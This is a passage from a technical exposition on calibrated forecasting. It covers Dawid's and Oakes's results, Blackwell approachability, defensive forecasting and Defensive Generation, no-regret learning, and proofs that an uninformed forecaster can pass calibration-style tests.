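$$\frac14\Bigl(1+\frac1{2^2}+\frac1{3^2}+\cdots\Bigr)=\frac{\pi^2}{24}.$$

A martingale with bounded variance converges, so the difference between the average forecast and the frequency of rain goes to zero.

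Dawid thought this result was damaging to the theory of coherence. Suppose a forecaster names a temperature each day and gives the maximum in Denver an even chance of exceeding it. After many days, the maximum has exceeded the named temperature 80% of the time. Most people would conclude that the forecasts are too low. But the forecaster's distribution already specifies a forecast for every possible past, including this one, and it still gives an even chance for the next day. A coherent forecaster has to regard the record as an extraordinary run of luck. Dawid concluded that forecasters should be ready to abandon their own distribution when its forecasts go badly wrong, although doing so is incoherent.

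In a comment published with the paper, Joseph Kadane accepted the theorem but not Dawid's interpretation of it. He pointed out that no finite record can contradict a statement about a limit, and that nobody could write down a distribution covering all future data and discoveries.

The conflict would disappear if some distribution gave calibrated forecasts whatever happened. Dawid doubted that one existed, and Oakes (1985) proved that none does.

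In *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, also from 1985, Dawid proposed another replacement for true probabilities. He showed that any two sequences of forecasts that both meet his calibration criterion must agree in the long run. If the criterion covers enough selections of days, the reason is the same as for two predictors in the batch setting: the two sequences cannot both pass a check on the days when one forecast is clearly higher than the other, so such days must eventually stop.

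Dawid proposed treating the agreed values as objective probabilities for that particular sequence of outcomes. Like $p^*(x)$, they depend on the information the forecasts use.

### Infinitely many checking rules

Forecasters can get around Oakes's result by choosing some of their forecasts at random. Foster and Vohra had used this idea for ordinary calibration, and Lehrer extended it to rules based on past outcomes. In *Calibration with Many Checking Rules* (2003), Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra also allowed rules that use the forecasts. They take any countable collection of rules (one that can be written as a list, possibly endless) and split the rounds each rule selects according to the forecast. They prove that a single forecasting scheme makes the average forecast match the frequency of the event on all the resulting subsequences, for every infinite sequence of outcomes.

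A countable list of checking rules can include every rule that a computer program could carry out, since all computer programs can be listed. Foster and Vohra point out that, with such a list, no computer could refute the forecasts in the long run by comparing them with frequencies. The forecasting scheme needs no knowledge of the weather, so passing these checks does not prove that the forecaster has any.

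The theorem concerns only the limit and does not establish how many rounds a given rule will need. Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues studied finite records and proved that, for $N$ rules, some randomised strategy keeps the largest gap to order $\sqrt{T\log N}$ with high probability, whatever the outcomes. The bound for honest forecasts has the same order but much smaller constants. They also covered infinite classes of limited complexity, but their proof shows only that a strategy exists, not how to compute it efficiently.

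### Defensive Generation

Farina and Perdomo's paper, from February 2026, gives an efficient method for some infinite classes of tests and for outcomes other than yes or no. In each round, the forecaster sees $x_t$ and produces a probability distribution $\mu_t$ over the possible outcomes, together with a list of statistics $p_t$ that describes it, such as its mean. A test $f$ can use the features, the statistics and the outcome. With $\tilde y_t$ drawn from $\mu_t$, its gap is

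$$\Bigl|\sum_{t=1}^T\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_t,p_t,y_t)\bigr]-\sum_{t=1}^T\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_t,p_t,\tilde y_t)\bigr]\Bigr|,$$

where the expectations also average over the forecaster's random choices. A method satisfies online outcome indistinguishability if the gap of every test in the class grows more slowly than $T$, whatever features and outcomes arrive. For yes-or-no outcomes, this is the earlier gap averaged over the forecaster's random choices.

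The paper treats three kinds of outcome:

| Outcome | Example | What a test can use from the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| One of $d$ categories | The next word in a text | The whole distribution |
| A number in a fixed range | A student's exam score | The averages of $y$, $y^2$, $y^3$ and so on, up to a chosen power |
| A list of numbers of limited total size | Rainfall in 50 states | The average of each number and of each product of two |

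Testing infinitely many functions is possible because many of them depend on the same few totals. Consider a yes-or-no outcome and all tests with weight $\theta\cdot x$, where $\theta$ is any list of coefficients. The gap of such a test satisfies

$$\Bigl|\sum_t(\theta\cdot x_t)(y_t-p_t)\Bigr|=\Bigl|\theta\cdot\sum_t x_t(y_t-p_t)\Bigr|\le\|\theta\|\,\Bigl\|\sum_t x_t(y_t-p_t)\Bigr\|.$$

The last sum is a vector that does not depend on $\theta$, so a forecaster who keeps it short passes every test whose coefficients are moderate. The martingale argument also applies to this vector. If no $x_t$ is longer than 1, the vector's typical length for an honest forecaster is at most $\sqrt T/2$, the same bound as for a single test.

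Farina and Perdomo work with a more general family, called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. Its functions behave like weighted sums of features, of which there may be infinitely many, and each function has a norm that measures how large its weights are. Their method, Defensive Generation, guarantees that

$$\mathrm{gap}\le\|h\|\,\sqrt{2D^2G\,T},$$

where $\|h\|$ is the norm of the function that defines the test, $D$ is the largest distance between two possible values of the statistics, and $G$ limits the size of the features. In the yes-or-no example, with $\theta$ and every $x_t$ no longer than 1, the guarantee for 10,000 rounds is 141. An honest forecaster's typical gap is at most 50, so the method comes within a factor of about three against an adversary. An earlier lower bound by Vovk shows that the $\sqrt T$ rate is the best possible for this problem.

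The method forecasts the statistics to offset past errors, then constructs a distribution with those statistics. Earlier methods for such outcomes had to go through all the tests one by one, but they need less data for some classes. For example, there are up to about $2\times10^{24}$ decision trees of depth 4 on 20 yes-or-no features. No computer could go through them all, but an honest forecaster's largest gap on them would very probably be below 550 in 10,000 rounds. Farina and Perdomo's method handles all these trees together, but its guarantee has a factor of $20^4=160{,}000$ in front of $\sqrt T$. Ignoring the other factors, the guaranteed average gap falls below 1 only after about 26 billion rounds.

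### Forecasting rain in 50 states

Farina and Perdomo illustrate the method with a forecaster who predicts each day's rainfall in all 50 American states. They scale the amounts so that the squares of the 50 numbers never add up to more than 1. The forecast is a joint distribution, and the guarantee covers three kinds of test:

- whether the average rainfall in each state is right, with days weighted by any linear function of the features;
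- whether the average product of the rainfall in two states is right, with the same choice of weights;
- whether the errors in a state's rainfall are unrelated to the forecast averages themselves.

Tests of products are needed because the same storm can bring rain to more than one state. Suppose that on half of all days a storm hits both Massachusetts and Rhode Island, and on other days both are dry. A forecaster who matches how often it rains in each state but treats the two as independent would simulate rain in both on only a quarter of days. The third kind of test would detect a forecaster who predicts too much rain whenever the forecast is high. It resembles the degree-2 condition that rules out overconfidence in the batch setting.

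After $T$ days, the error per day is guaranteed to be at most $4\|\theta\|\sqrt{(B^2+2)/T}$, where $B$ is the largest length of the feature vector. If $B$ and $\|\theta\|$ are both 1, this bound is about 0.07 after 10,000 days, or 27 years. If the rain is spread evenly over the country, no state's amount can exceed 0.14 and no product can exceed 0.02, so the guarantee is weak for averages and useless for products. Lowering the bound for products to 0.02 would take about 330 years of daily forecasts. These are worst-case figures, and actual errors may be much smaller.

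The forecast distributions also don't resemble real rainfall. Each one consists of at most 101 possible rainfall maps, two for each of the 50 dimensions and one for the average. (A footnote in the paper gives 51, but the construction the paper proves correct uses 101.) Apart from the average, every map has the largest total size that the scaling allows, and some can contain negative amounts of rain. Anyone who looked at a whole map could immediately recognise it as simulated, but the permitted tests use only averages and products, which a distribution that includes negative rain can still match.

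## How does Blackwell approachability guarantee success against any outcomes?

No fixed forecasting rule stays calibrated against an adversary who knows the rule. If the past and today's features determine the forecast, the adversary can work out $p_t$ in advance and choose rain when $p_t<0.5$ and a dry day otherwise. It then rains on every day with a forecast of 30% and on no day with a forecast of 60%. At every forecast value, the frequency of rain differs from the forecast by at least 0.5, so the ECE never falls below 0.5. A single test that gives weight 1 to forecasts below 0.5 and −1 to all others detects this failure, because its gap after $T$ rounds is at least $T/2$.

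The forecaster can avoid this trap by choosing forecasts at random, since the adversary has to choose the outcome without seeing the draw. The probabilities used in the draw must also respond to past errors. David Blackwell's 1956 theorem about repeated games shows that suitable probabilities always exist, and its proof leads to a simple way of computing them.

### Blackwell's theorem

In each round of the game, a player and an opponent choose actions, possibly at random, and the player receives a list of numbers instead of a single payoff. The player wants the average of these payoff vectors to end up in a chosen set $S$. Blackwell called $S$ approachable if the player has a strategy that brings the distance between the average and $S$ to zero, whatever the opponent does. Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan (2010), in *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent*, state his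 theorem in this form:

*A closed convex set $S$ is approachable exactly when, for every choice of probabilities by the opponent, the player has a response that puts the expected payoff in $S$.*

The condition describes an easier game, in which the opponent moves first and reveals the probabilities. It is necessary because if no response to some choice of probabilities reaches $S$, the opponent can repeat that choice forever and keep the average away from $S$. By the theorem, the condition is also sufficient.

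Moving first can be a disadvantage in a single round. Abernethy and colleagues give an example in which the player chooses a number $x$ between 0 and 1, the opponent then chooses $y$ from the same range, and the payoff is the pair $(x,y)$. The target is the set of pairs with equal entries. A player who knew $y$ would choose $x=y$, but no single $x$ works for every $y$. Over many rounds, the player can copy the opponent's previous move. After $T$ rounds, the average $x$ and the average $y$ differ by at most $1/T$, because all the terms in their difference cancel except the first $x$ and the last $y$.

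If $x$ is a forecast and $y$ is the outcome, this is the problem of matching the average forecast to the frequency of rain. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) derives the same copying rule for it. In the climate where it rains on every odd day and no others, copying yesterday's weather gives a completely wrong forecast every day from the second day on. The averages still match, which is all the rule was designed to achieve. A forecaster who wants other guarantees has to add components for them to the payoff vector.

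Blackwell's strategy is geometric. Suppose the average payoff $\bar f_{t-1}$ lies outside $S$, and let $s$ be the nearest point of $S$. The player looks for an action whose expected payoff $f_t$ satisfies

$$(\bar f_{t-1}-s)\cdot(f_t-s)\le0$$

whatever the opponent does. In other words, the new payoff should lie on the same side as $S$ of the plane that touches $S$ at $s$. The left-hand side is a single number, so von Neumann's minimax theorem applies. It says that in a game with a single number as payoff, a player who may randomise can guarantee as much by moving first as by responding to the opponent's probabilities. A response could put $f_t$ in $S$, where the inequality holds, so some action guarantees the inequality in advance.

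The distance $d_t$ from the average expected payoff to $S$ then shrinks, because

$$\begin{aligned}
t^2d_t^2&\le\bigl\|(t-1)(\bar f_{t-1}-s)+(f_t-s)\bigr\|^2\\
&\le(t-1)^2d_{t-1}^2+\|f_t-s\|^2.
\end{aligned}$$

If no payoff is longer than $L$ and $S$ contains the origin, the last term is at most $(2L)^2$. Summing this bound over the $T$ rounds gives $T^2d_T^2\le4L^2T$, so the distance $d_T$ is at most $2L/\sqrt T$.

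### Tests as coordinates

The violation of a test $a$ in round $t$ is $a(x_t,p_t)(y_t-p_t)$. We can make each test's violation one coordinate of the payoff vector. The forecaster passes every test in the long run if the average vector approaches the origin.

Blackwell's condition is easy to check here. The opponent's choice of probabilities is just a probability $q$ of rain. A forecaster who knew $q$ could report it, and the expected violation of every test would be

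$$a(x,q)\,(q-q)=0.$$

The same response works for any number of tests because the true probability passes all of them. A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can therefore do almost as well in the long run as one who learns the probability of rain from the adversary each morning.

This argument needs two adjustments. Tests may change abruptly with the forecast, so the forecaster uses a finite grid of values $0,1/m,2/m,\dots,1$. The nearest grid value may differ from $q$ by up to $1/(2m)$, which can change the expected violations by the same amount. The features also change from round to round, whereas Blackwell's players repeat the same game. The argument still holds because the forecaster sees $x_t$ before reporting and has a good response for every $x_t$. *Online Minimax Multiobjective Optimization* (Lee, Noarov and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version for games that change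 every round.

Mathematicians proved the result for ordinary calibration in several ways. Foster and Hart list a 1995 proof by Hart that uses the minimax theorem and a 1996 procedure by Hart and Mas-Colell that uses approachability. Hart treated the whole sequence of rounds as one game in which the forecaster chooses an entire algorithm as a single action, so the proof shows that a good algorithm exists without providing one. Fudenberg and Levine later applied the minimax theorem to one round at a time. In *Online Multivalid Learning*, Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021) turned this round-by-round version into an efficient algorithm for multicalibration.

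Blackwell's strategy gives a weak bound when there are many tests. With $N$ tests, a payoff vector can be as long as $\sqrt N$, so the strategy only keeps the average violation below about $\sqrt{N/T}$ after $T$ rounds. With 10,000 tests and 10,000 rounds, this bound is 1, which guarantees nothing. Measuring progress by the vector's largest coordinate instead of its length solves this problem.

### The algorithm

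For each test $a$, add its negative $-a$ to the list, so that only positive violations matter, and let $M$ be the number of tests on the extended list. In each round, the forecaster does the following:

1. Give each test a weight $w_a$ proportional to $e^{\eta V_a}$, where $V_a$ is the test's total violation so far and $\eta$ is a small positive number. Scale the weights so that they add up to 1.
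2. After seeing $x_t$, let $h(p)=\sum_a w_a\,a(x_t,p)$ be the weighted sum of the tests at the forecast $p$.
3. If $h(1)\ge0$, report 1. Otherwise, if $h(0)\le0$, report 0.
4. In the remaining case, $h(0)>0$ and $h(1)<0$. Find two adjacent grid points $l$ and $u$ where $h$ changes sign, so that $h(l)>0\ge h(u)$. Report $l$ with probability $|h(u)|/(h(l)+|h(u)|)$ and $u$ otherwise.

If $h(p)$ is positive, then after a forecast of $p$, rain would make the most heavily weighted violations worse on balance and a dry day would reduce them, so the forecast should be higher. If $h(p)$ is negative, the forecast should be lower. In step 4, the forecaster finds neighbouring values where $h$ changes from positive to negative and chooses between them at random. Abernethy and colleagues use this mixture for calibration. They find the two values by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about ten evaluations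 of $h$ on a grid of 1,000 values.

To see why the mixture works, suppose the forecaster reports $p$ and the outcome is $y$. The weighted sum of the violations is then $h(p)(y-p)$. If the forecaster reports 1, the sum is $h(1)(y-1)$, which is never positive because $h(1)\ge0$ and $y\le1$. If the forecaster reports 0, the sum is $h(0)\,y$, which is never positive because $h(0)\le0$ and $y\ge0$.

For the mixture, let $A$ be the probability of reporting $l$ times $h(l)$. The choice of probabilities makes the corresponding product for $u$ equal to $-A$. The expected weighted violation is therefore

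$$A(y-l)-A(y-u)=A(u-l)=\frac Am.$$

The outcome $y$ has dropped out, so it makes no difference what the adversary chooses. Both $h(l)$ and $|h(u)|$ are at most 1, which implies that

$$A=\frac{h(l)\,|h(u)|}{h(l)+|h(u)|}\le\frac12.$$

The expected weighted violation is therefore at most $1/(2m)$ in every case. This is also the largest error that rounding to the grid could cause for a forecaster who knew $q$.

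Suppose the grid spacing is 0.1, with $h(0.4)=0.3$ and $h(0.5)=-0.1$. The forecaster reports 0.4 with probability $0.1/0.4=0.25$ and 0.5 with probability 0.75.

| Forecast | Probability | $h$ | Violation if it rains | Violation if it is dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.18 | −0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.1 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| Expected | | | 0.0075 | 0.0075 |

Here $A=0.25\times0.3=0.075$, and multiplying by the spacing of 0.1 gives an expected violation of 0.0075. Always reporting 0.4 would risk a violation of 0.18, and always reporting 0.5 would risk 0.05. With a spacing of 0.01 and the same two values of $h$ at neighbouring points, the expected violation would be 0.00075. The random choice would then be between forecasts such as 40% and 41%, which few users would treat differently.

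### How quickly the largest violation shrinks

Keeping the weighted violation small is enough to keep every violation small, because the tests with the largest totals carry most of the weight. To make this precise, follow the sum

$$\Phi_t=\sum_a e^{\eta V_a},$$

where $V_a$ is the total violation after $t$ rounds. At the start, every $V_a$ is 0 and the sum is $M$. In one round, a test's total changes by some $z_a$ between −1 and 1. For $\eta\le1$,

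$$e^{\eta z_a}\le1+\eta z_a+\eta^2,$$

so the sum grows by a factor of at most $1+\eta\sum_aw_az_a+\eta^2$. The forecaster's choice keeps the expected value of $\sum_aw_az_a$ to at most $1/(2m)$. Since $1+r\le e^r$, we get

$$\mathbb{E}[\Phi_T]\le M\exp\Bigl(\eta^2T+\frac{\eta T}{2m}\Bigr).$$

A single test with a large total would by itself make $\Phi_T$ large, because $e^{\eta V_a}\le\Phi_T$ for every test. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, we find that

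$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max_aV_a\bigr]\le\frac{\ln M}{\eta}+\eta T+\frac{T}{2m}.$$

The choice $\eta=\sqrt{(\ln M)/T}$ makes the first two terms equal. After division by $T$, the largest average violation is, in expectation, at most

$$2\sqrt{\frac{\ln M}{T}}+\frac1{2m}.$$

The rate is therefore $\sqrt{\log(\text{number of tests})/T}$, as long as the grid is fine enough. For 10,000 rounds, the first term allows a gap of about 551 with 1,000 tests and about 762 with a million. An honest forecaster's gaps would very probably stay below 230 and 296 respectively, so the bounds guaranteed against an adversary are about two and a half times as large. Lee and colleagues prove a bound of the same form with larger constants, and show that it holds with high probability, not just on average.

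The number of tests affects the running time much more than the error, because in general the forecaster has to update every weight in every round. For multicalibration, Gupta and colleagues show that only the subsets containing the current case require work. If no case belongs to more than $d$ subsets, they can also replace the logarithm of the number of subsets in the error bound with $\log d$, so the bound can be useful even for infinitely many subsets.

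### From single tests to multicalibration

How well this works for multicalibration depends on how we combine the errors at different forecast values. Gupta and colleagues sort the forecasts into $n$ buckets and use one test for each combination of a subset and a bucket. For $k$ subsets, the extended list has only $2kn$ tests. With 100 subsets, 20 buckets, 10,000 rounds and a fine grid inside the buckets, the bound for each combination is about 0.058.

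This bound is weighted by cell size, so it doesn't limit the error in a cell with fewer than 5.8% of the rounds. As in the batch setting, a forecaster could also keep the error in every cell small by spreading the forecasts over many values. Gupta and colleagues therefore warn that the guarantee is meaningful only when the tolerance is much smaller than $1/n$.

Bounding the full multicalibration error, which adds up the errors at all forecast values, takes the tests that put weight 1 or −1 on one subset at each forecast value. There are $2^{m+1}$ patterns of signs for a grid of $m+1$ values, so $k$ subsets give $M=k\,2^{m+1}$ tests, with the negatives already included. The bound on the expected total error becomes

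$$2\sqrt{T\bigl(\ln k+(m+1)\ln2\bigr)}+\frac T{2m}.$$

A finer grid reduces the rounding error in the second term but adds tests to the first. If $k$ is not too large, the first term is of order $\sqrt{mT}$ and the second is of order $T/m$. Setting $m$ to about $T^{1/3}$ makes both of order $T^{2/3}$. The average error then falls as $T^{-1/3}$, so reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^3$ rounds. The same exponent appears in the sample size for the batch setting.

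For 100 subsets, a million rounds and a grid of spacing 0.01, the bound is about 22,300, or 0.022 per round. If the true probabilities lay on the same grid, a forecaster who knew and reported them would very probably have an error below 6,300. Researchers have since found that calibration alone can be achieved at a better rate than $T^{2/3}$, although no algorithm can reach $\sqrt T$.

The number of tests in this example is about $2.5\times10^{32}$, but the forecaster doesn't have to list them. Let $E_{S,v}$ be the number of events on subset $S$ after the forecast $v$, minus the number that the forecasts implied. Summing over all sign patterns gives

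$$h(v)=\sum_{S\ni x_t}W_S\,\tanh(\eta E_{S,v}),$$

where $W_S$ is proportional to the product of $\cosh(\eta E_{S,v})$ over all grid values, and the $W_S$ add up to 1 over all subsets. The forecaster only needs the $k(m+1)$ running totals $E_{S,v}$, which is 10,100 numbers in the example. Subsets with large errors get more weight, and each one pushes the forecast up where it has been too low and down where it has been too high.

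For ordinary calibration, where everyone forms the only subset, $h(v)$ has the same sign as the running total $E_v$. With the grid 0, 0.5 and 1, the first four days might go like this:

| Day | Totals at 0, 0.5 and 1 | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | Dry |
| 2 | 0, 0, −1 | 0 | Rain |
| 3 | 1, 0, −1 | 0.5 | Rain |
| 4 | 1, 0.5, −1 | 0.5 or 1 | |

By the fourth day, forecasts of 0.5 have been too low and forecasts of 1 too high. For small $\eta$, the forecaster reports 0.5 that day with probability about two thirds and 1 with probability about one third. The method chooses forecasts only so that their errors are likely to cancel earlier errors, and it never estimates the chance of rain.

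### Defensive forecasting

If every test changes continuously with the forecast, the forecaster doesn't need to randomize. In step 4, $h$ is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so a continuous $h$ must equal 0 at some $p$ in between. If the forecaster reports this $p$, the weighted violation is $0\times(y-p)=0$ for any outcome, even if the adversary sees the forecast before choosing $y$. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer introduced this method in 2005 and called it *Defensive forecasting*.

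The method is consistent with the failure of fixed rules, because the test they failed has a weight that jumps from 1 to −1 at a forecast of 0.5. If the weight instead falls steadily from 1 at 0.4 to −1 at 0.6, it is 0 at 0.5, so a forecaster facing only this test can keep reporting 0.5 without any further violation. Those forecasts can still be badly calibrated in the ordinary sense, for example if it never rains on those days.

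Vovk and his colleagues treat a test as a gambler, called the sceptic. In each round of the game in *Predictions as statements and decisions*, the sceptic announces a bet, specifying how the winnings depend on the forecast and the outcome. The bet must not favour the sceptic if the forecast is correct, so growth in the sceptic's capital counts as evidence against the forecasts. Under a mild continuity condition, the forecaster, after seeing the bet, can always choose a forecast that prevents this capital from growing, whatever the outcome.

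Perdomo and Recht give an elementary version, in which each test's weight is simply its past total violation. Let $\Phi(x,p)$ now be the vector of all tests' outputs, and let $V_t$ be the vector of their total violations. With $h(p)=V_{t-1}\cdot\Phi(x_t,p)$,

$$\begin{aligned}
\|V_t\|^2&=\|V_{t-1}\|^2+2h(p_t)(y_t-p_t)+(y_t-p_t)^2\|\Phi(x_t,p_t)\|^2\\
&\le\|V_{t-1}\|^2+R^2,
\end{aligned}$$

where $R$ is the greatest length of $\Phi$. The total violation vector is therefore never longer than $R\sqrt T$. This is Blackwell's strategy with the origin as the target, but finding the root of a function replaces the minimax theorem. The bound depends on $R$ and not on the number of coordinates, so the method also works for infinitely many features. Farina and Perdomo's Defensive Generation extends it to other kinds of outcome.

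Exact calibration uses discontinuous tests, each of which selects a single forecast value. Smooth calibration relaxes the requirement by allowing only test functions that change gradually with the forecast. A deterministic forecaster can satisfy it with a total error of order $\sqrt T$ for all functions with a slope of at most 1. The guarantees are weaker for steeper functions, which come closer to selecting a single value.

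Alternatively, one can make a smooth forecast and then add a little randomness. Perdomo and Recht round each forecast at random to one of the two nearest grid values, with probabilities that preserve the average. On a grid with spacing 0.05, for example, a forecast of 0.89 becomes 0.90 with probability 0.8 and 0.85 with probability 0.2. (The paper swaps these two probabilities, but its proof requires them as given here.) After rounding, a test for a single grid value behaves on average like a continuous function of the original forecast. With $T^{1/3}$ grid values, the error at each value is at most of order $T^{2/3}$. This guarantee is weaker than the earlier one, where $T^{2/3}$ bounds the sum over all values.

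Vovk (2007), in *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, shows that randomised forecasting follows in general from the deterministic kind, because smearing an arbitrary test over nearby forecasts makes it continuous. The forecaster never has to randomise over more forecasts than there are possible outcomes, so two are enough for rain or no rain.

### The equivalence with no-regret learning

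Updating weights by an exponential of past results is also a standard method for learning from expert advice. In each round, a learner divides a stake among several experts and then sees how much each one gained. The learner's regret is the total gain of the best single expert minus the learner's own. A no-regret algorithm guarantees that the regret per round goes to zero, whatever the gains are. With $N$ experts, the exponential method guarantees regret per round of order $\sqrt{(\log N)/T}$ after $T$ rounds.

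Collina and colleagues use this to explain the forecasting algorithm. They imagine an opponent who bets on the tests and gains each test's violation in proportion to the bet on it. If the opponent uses a no-regret algorithm, the average gain is nearly as large as the largest average violation. But the forecaster sees the bets and chooses each forecast so that the expected gain is about zero, so the largest average violation must also be small. Any no-regret algorithm could choose the bets, so improvements in no-regret algorithms carry over to forecasting.

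Blackwell pointed out that approachability solves the problem of expert advice. The payoff vector has one coordinate for each expert, equal to the amount by which that expert has done better than the learner, and the target is the set of vectors with no positive coordinate. A learner who knew the next gains could follow the best expert, which would put the payoff in the target, so the condition of the theorem holds.

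Abernethy and colleagues extended the connection to all problems in which a learner picks a point from a bounded convex set and incurs a loss that is linear in that point. They showed how to convert any no-regret algorithm for such problems into an approachability algorithm, and vice versa, with the error growing by at most a constant factor. In the conversion to approachability, the no-regret algorithm chooses which half-space to aim at in each round. Using gradient descent for this step, they obtained a calibration algorithm whose running time per round grows only with the logarithm of the number of grid values, whereas the running time of earlier algorithms grew as a power of that number. The total error is again of order $T^{2/3}$ with the best grid.

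The problems are equivalent in the sense that an algorithm for one can serve as a component in an algorithm for the other, but a sequence of forecasts that solves one may not solve the other. *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent* (Lee, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2026) adds a third problem, gradient equilibrium, which requires the average slope of the losses, taken at the learner's own choices, to go to zero. If the loss is half the squared error, the slope is $p_t-y_t$, so the average forecast must match the frequency of rain. Copying yesterday's outcome achieves this in the alternating weather, but its Brier score is close to 1. A constant forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25, so copying has a regret of about 0.75 per day for the Brier score.

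### Approaching several targets at once

A forecaster may want to combine methods, for instance one that is efficient for calibration and another that handles multiaccuracy on an infinite class. Each method has its own target, but the forecaster can make only one forecast per round. Hu, Tian and Yang prove in *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (2026) that targets approachable separately may not be approachable together. For example, suppose one target requires the average forecast to match the frequency of rain, and the other requires it to match the frequency of dry days. A forecaster can meet the first by repeating yesterday's outcome, or the second by reporting its opposite. But if it rains every day, no forecaster can meet both, because the first requires an average forecast near 1 and the second an average near 0.

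Hu and his co-authors give a condition that rules out such conflicts. For any choice of a half-space containing each target, and any weights on the targets that add up to 1, the player must have an action that works whatever the opponent does. An action works if the weighted average of the amounts by which the payoffs overshoot their half-spaces is at most zero. Under this condition, a separate no-regret learner can choose the half-space for each target, and one strategy approaches all the targets at an explicit rate.

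Calibration and multiaccuracy satisfy the condition because their payoffs are all proportional to the forecast error, so reporting the true probability makes every expected payoff zero. The minimax theorem turns this response into a randomised forecast that the forecaster can choose before knowing that probability.

The general condition is most useful when there are more than two possible outcomes. A forecast is then a list of probabilities rather than a point on a line, so mixing two neighbouring points no longer works. Hu and his co-authors instead find the mixture by linear programming. With $k$ outcomes, their method needs about $(1/\varepsilon)^{k+1}$ rounds to reduce the error to $\varepsilon$, which gives $1/\varepsilon^3$ for rain or no rain. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.1 takes 1,000 rounds with two outcomes and 100,000 with four.

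## Can a forecaster who knows nothing pass the tests?

The algorithm built on Blackwell's theorem lets a forecaster pass long lists of tests without knowing anything about the weather. A tester who sees a good record therefore cannot tell whether it came from an expert. Economists who study how to test experts call a test manipulable if a forecaster who knows nothing can pass it with high probability, whatever the outcomes are.

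### Calibration tests

Foster and Vohra published the first result of this kind in 1998. It concerns $K$, the calibration part of the Brier score. They showed that a single randomised method achieves

$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\Pr[K_T<\varepsilon]>1-\varepsilon$$

for every $\varepsilon>0$ and every sequence of outcomes, where $K_T$ is the value of $K$ after $T$ rounds. The probability comes only from the forecaster's own random draws.

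In their survey, Foster and Vohra prove a slightly weaker version with the minimax theorem, treating the whole record as one game in which the forecaster's loss is $K$. A forecaster who knew Nature's probabilities could round each day's conditional probability of rain to a multiple of $1/k$ and keep the expected loss on a long enough record to at most $1/k$. The minimax theorem guarantees that a forecaster can achieve the same bound without knowing the probabilities. The proof uses only the fact that a forecaster who knows the probabilities does well on the calibration test, which raises the question of which other tests it covers.

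Lehrer (2001), in *Any Inspection is Manipulable*, considered an inspector who can check more than the frequency of rain. After each history, a checking rule names a set $U$ of possible outcomes and an event $C$ within it. If the weather can be sunny, cloudy or rainy, for example, a rule might ask how often it is sunny after a wet day, counting only the days that turn out sunny or cloudy. If the outcome falls in $U$, the rule records the error

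$$\mu(U)\,\mathbf{1}_C-\mu(C),$$

where $\mu$ is the forecast distribution and $\mathbf{1}_C$ is 1 if $C$ happened. The forecaster passes if the average of these errors goes to zero, or if the rule applies only finitely often.

The inspector may also draw the rule at random. Lehrer proves that a forecaster who knows the probabilities of the draw, but not its result, has a method that passes with probability 1 on every sequence of outcomes. If the list of rules is countable, the inspector could give each rule a positive probability, and the forecaster's method would then pass every rule on the list.

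The proof turns each day's forecast into a game in which Nature and the forecaster each name an outcome. If both outcomes are in $U$, the forecaster loses 1 when only Nature's is in $C$ and gains 1 when only the forecaster's is. In all other cases the forecaster scores 0. Swapping the two choices reverses the sign of the score, so neither player has an advantage. This remains true if we add up the games for many rules, with any weights. The forecaster can therefore choose outcomes with probabilities that give an expected loss of at most zero, whatever Nature does. These probabilities are a forecast, so the forecaster can announce them instead of drawing an outcome at random.

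Lehrer sets each rule's weight to its average error so far, divided by one more than the number of days on which it has applied. In his worked example, the forecaster gives each of three outcomes a probability of one third on the first day, and outcome $a$ occurs. With the rules and errors he assumes, the combined game on the second day is a scaled-down version of rock-paper-scissors, and the forecaster again gives each outcome one third. Each new error tends to offset the earlier ones, and an extension of Blackwell's argument shows that the average errors go to zero.

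These rules can depend on past outcomes and past forecasts but not on the current forecast. Calibration tests also use the current forecast, and to pass them the forecaster must choose its forecasts partly at random, as in *Calibration with Many Checking Rules*. No method passes every conceivable rule. Lehrer combines his theorem with Oakes's to show that passing a countable list of rules never guarantees passing all the others.

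### Any test that honest experts pass

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, showed that the argument also applies to tests other than calibration. Take any test that examines a fixed number of forecasts and outcomes and then passes or fails the forecaster. Suppose that a forecaster who reports the true conditional probabilities passes with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, whatever process generates the outcomes. Then some randomised method passes with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ on every sequence of outcomes.

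A test that lasts one day shows why. If $\varepsilon$ is 5%, the test cannot fail a forecast of 50% when it rains, because an expert for whom 50% was the truth would then fail half the time. The same is true on a dry day, so anyone can pass by saying 50%. For longer tests, suppose that the process is drawn at random from several. The result is again a single process with its own conditional probabilities, and a forecaster who knew them would pass. Some method therefore passes however the process is drawn, and a minimax theorem due to Fan then implies that one randomised method works against every sequence.

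Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, removed the fixed length. In their model, a tester called Alice announces a test, and Bob, who may or may not be an expert, then gives her a theory. The theory states the probability of rain after every possible history. Alice may reject it at any later time. Their result has two conditions:

- whatever the process, the test rejects the true theory with probability at most $\varepsilon$;
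- the test is future-independent, meaning that a rejection depends only on the data so far and on the theory's predictions up to that point.

For any $\delta>0$, Bob can then draw a single theory at random, before any data arrive, in a way that keeps the probability that Alice rejects it at most $\varepsilon+\delta$, whatever the data turn out to be and however long she collects them.

Shmaya (2008), in *Many inspections are manipulable*, proved that even an infinite record would not help the tester, as long as the expert forecasts one period at a time and the test is a Borel function. This condition covers any test built from finite records in countably many logical steps. Under the axiom of choice, there are tests outside this class that nobody can manipulate. Shmaya's proof shows that the forecasts exist but, unlike Lehrer's, does not construct them.

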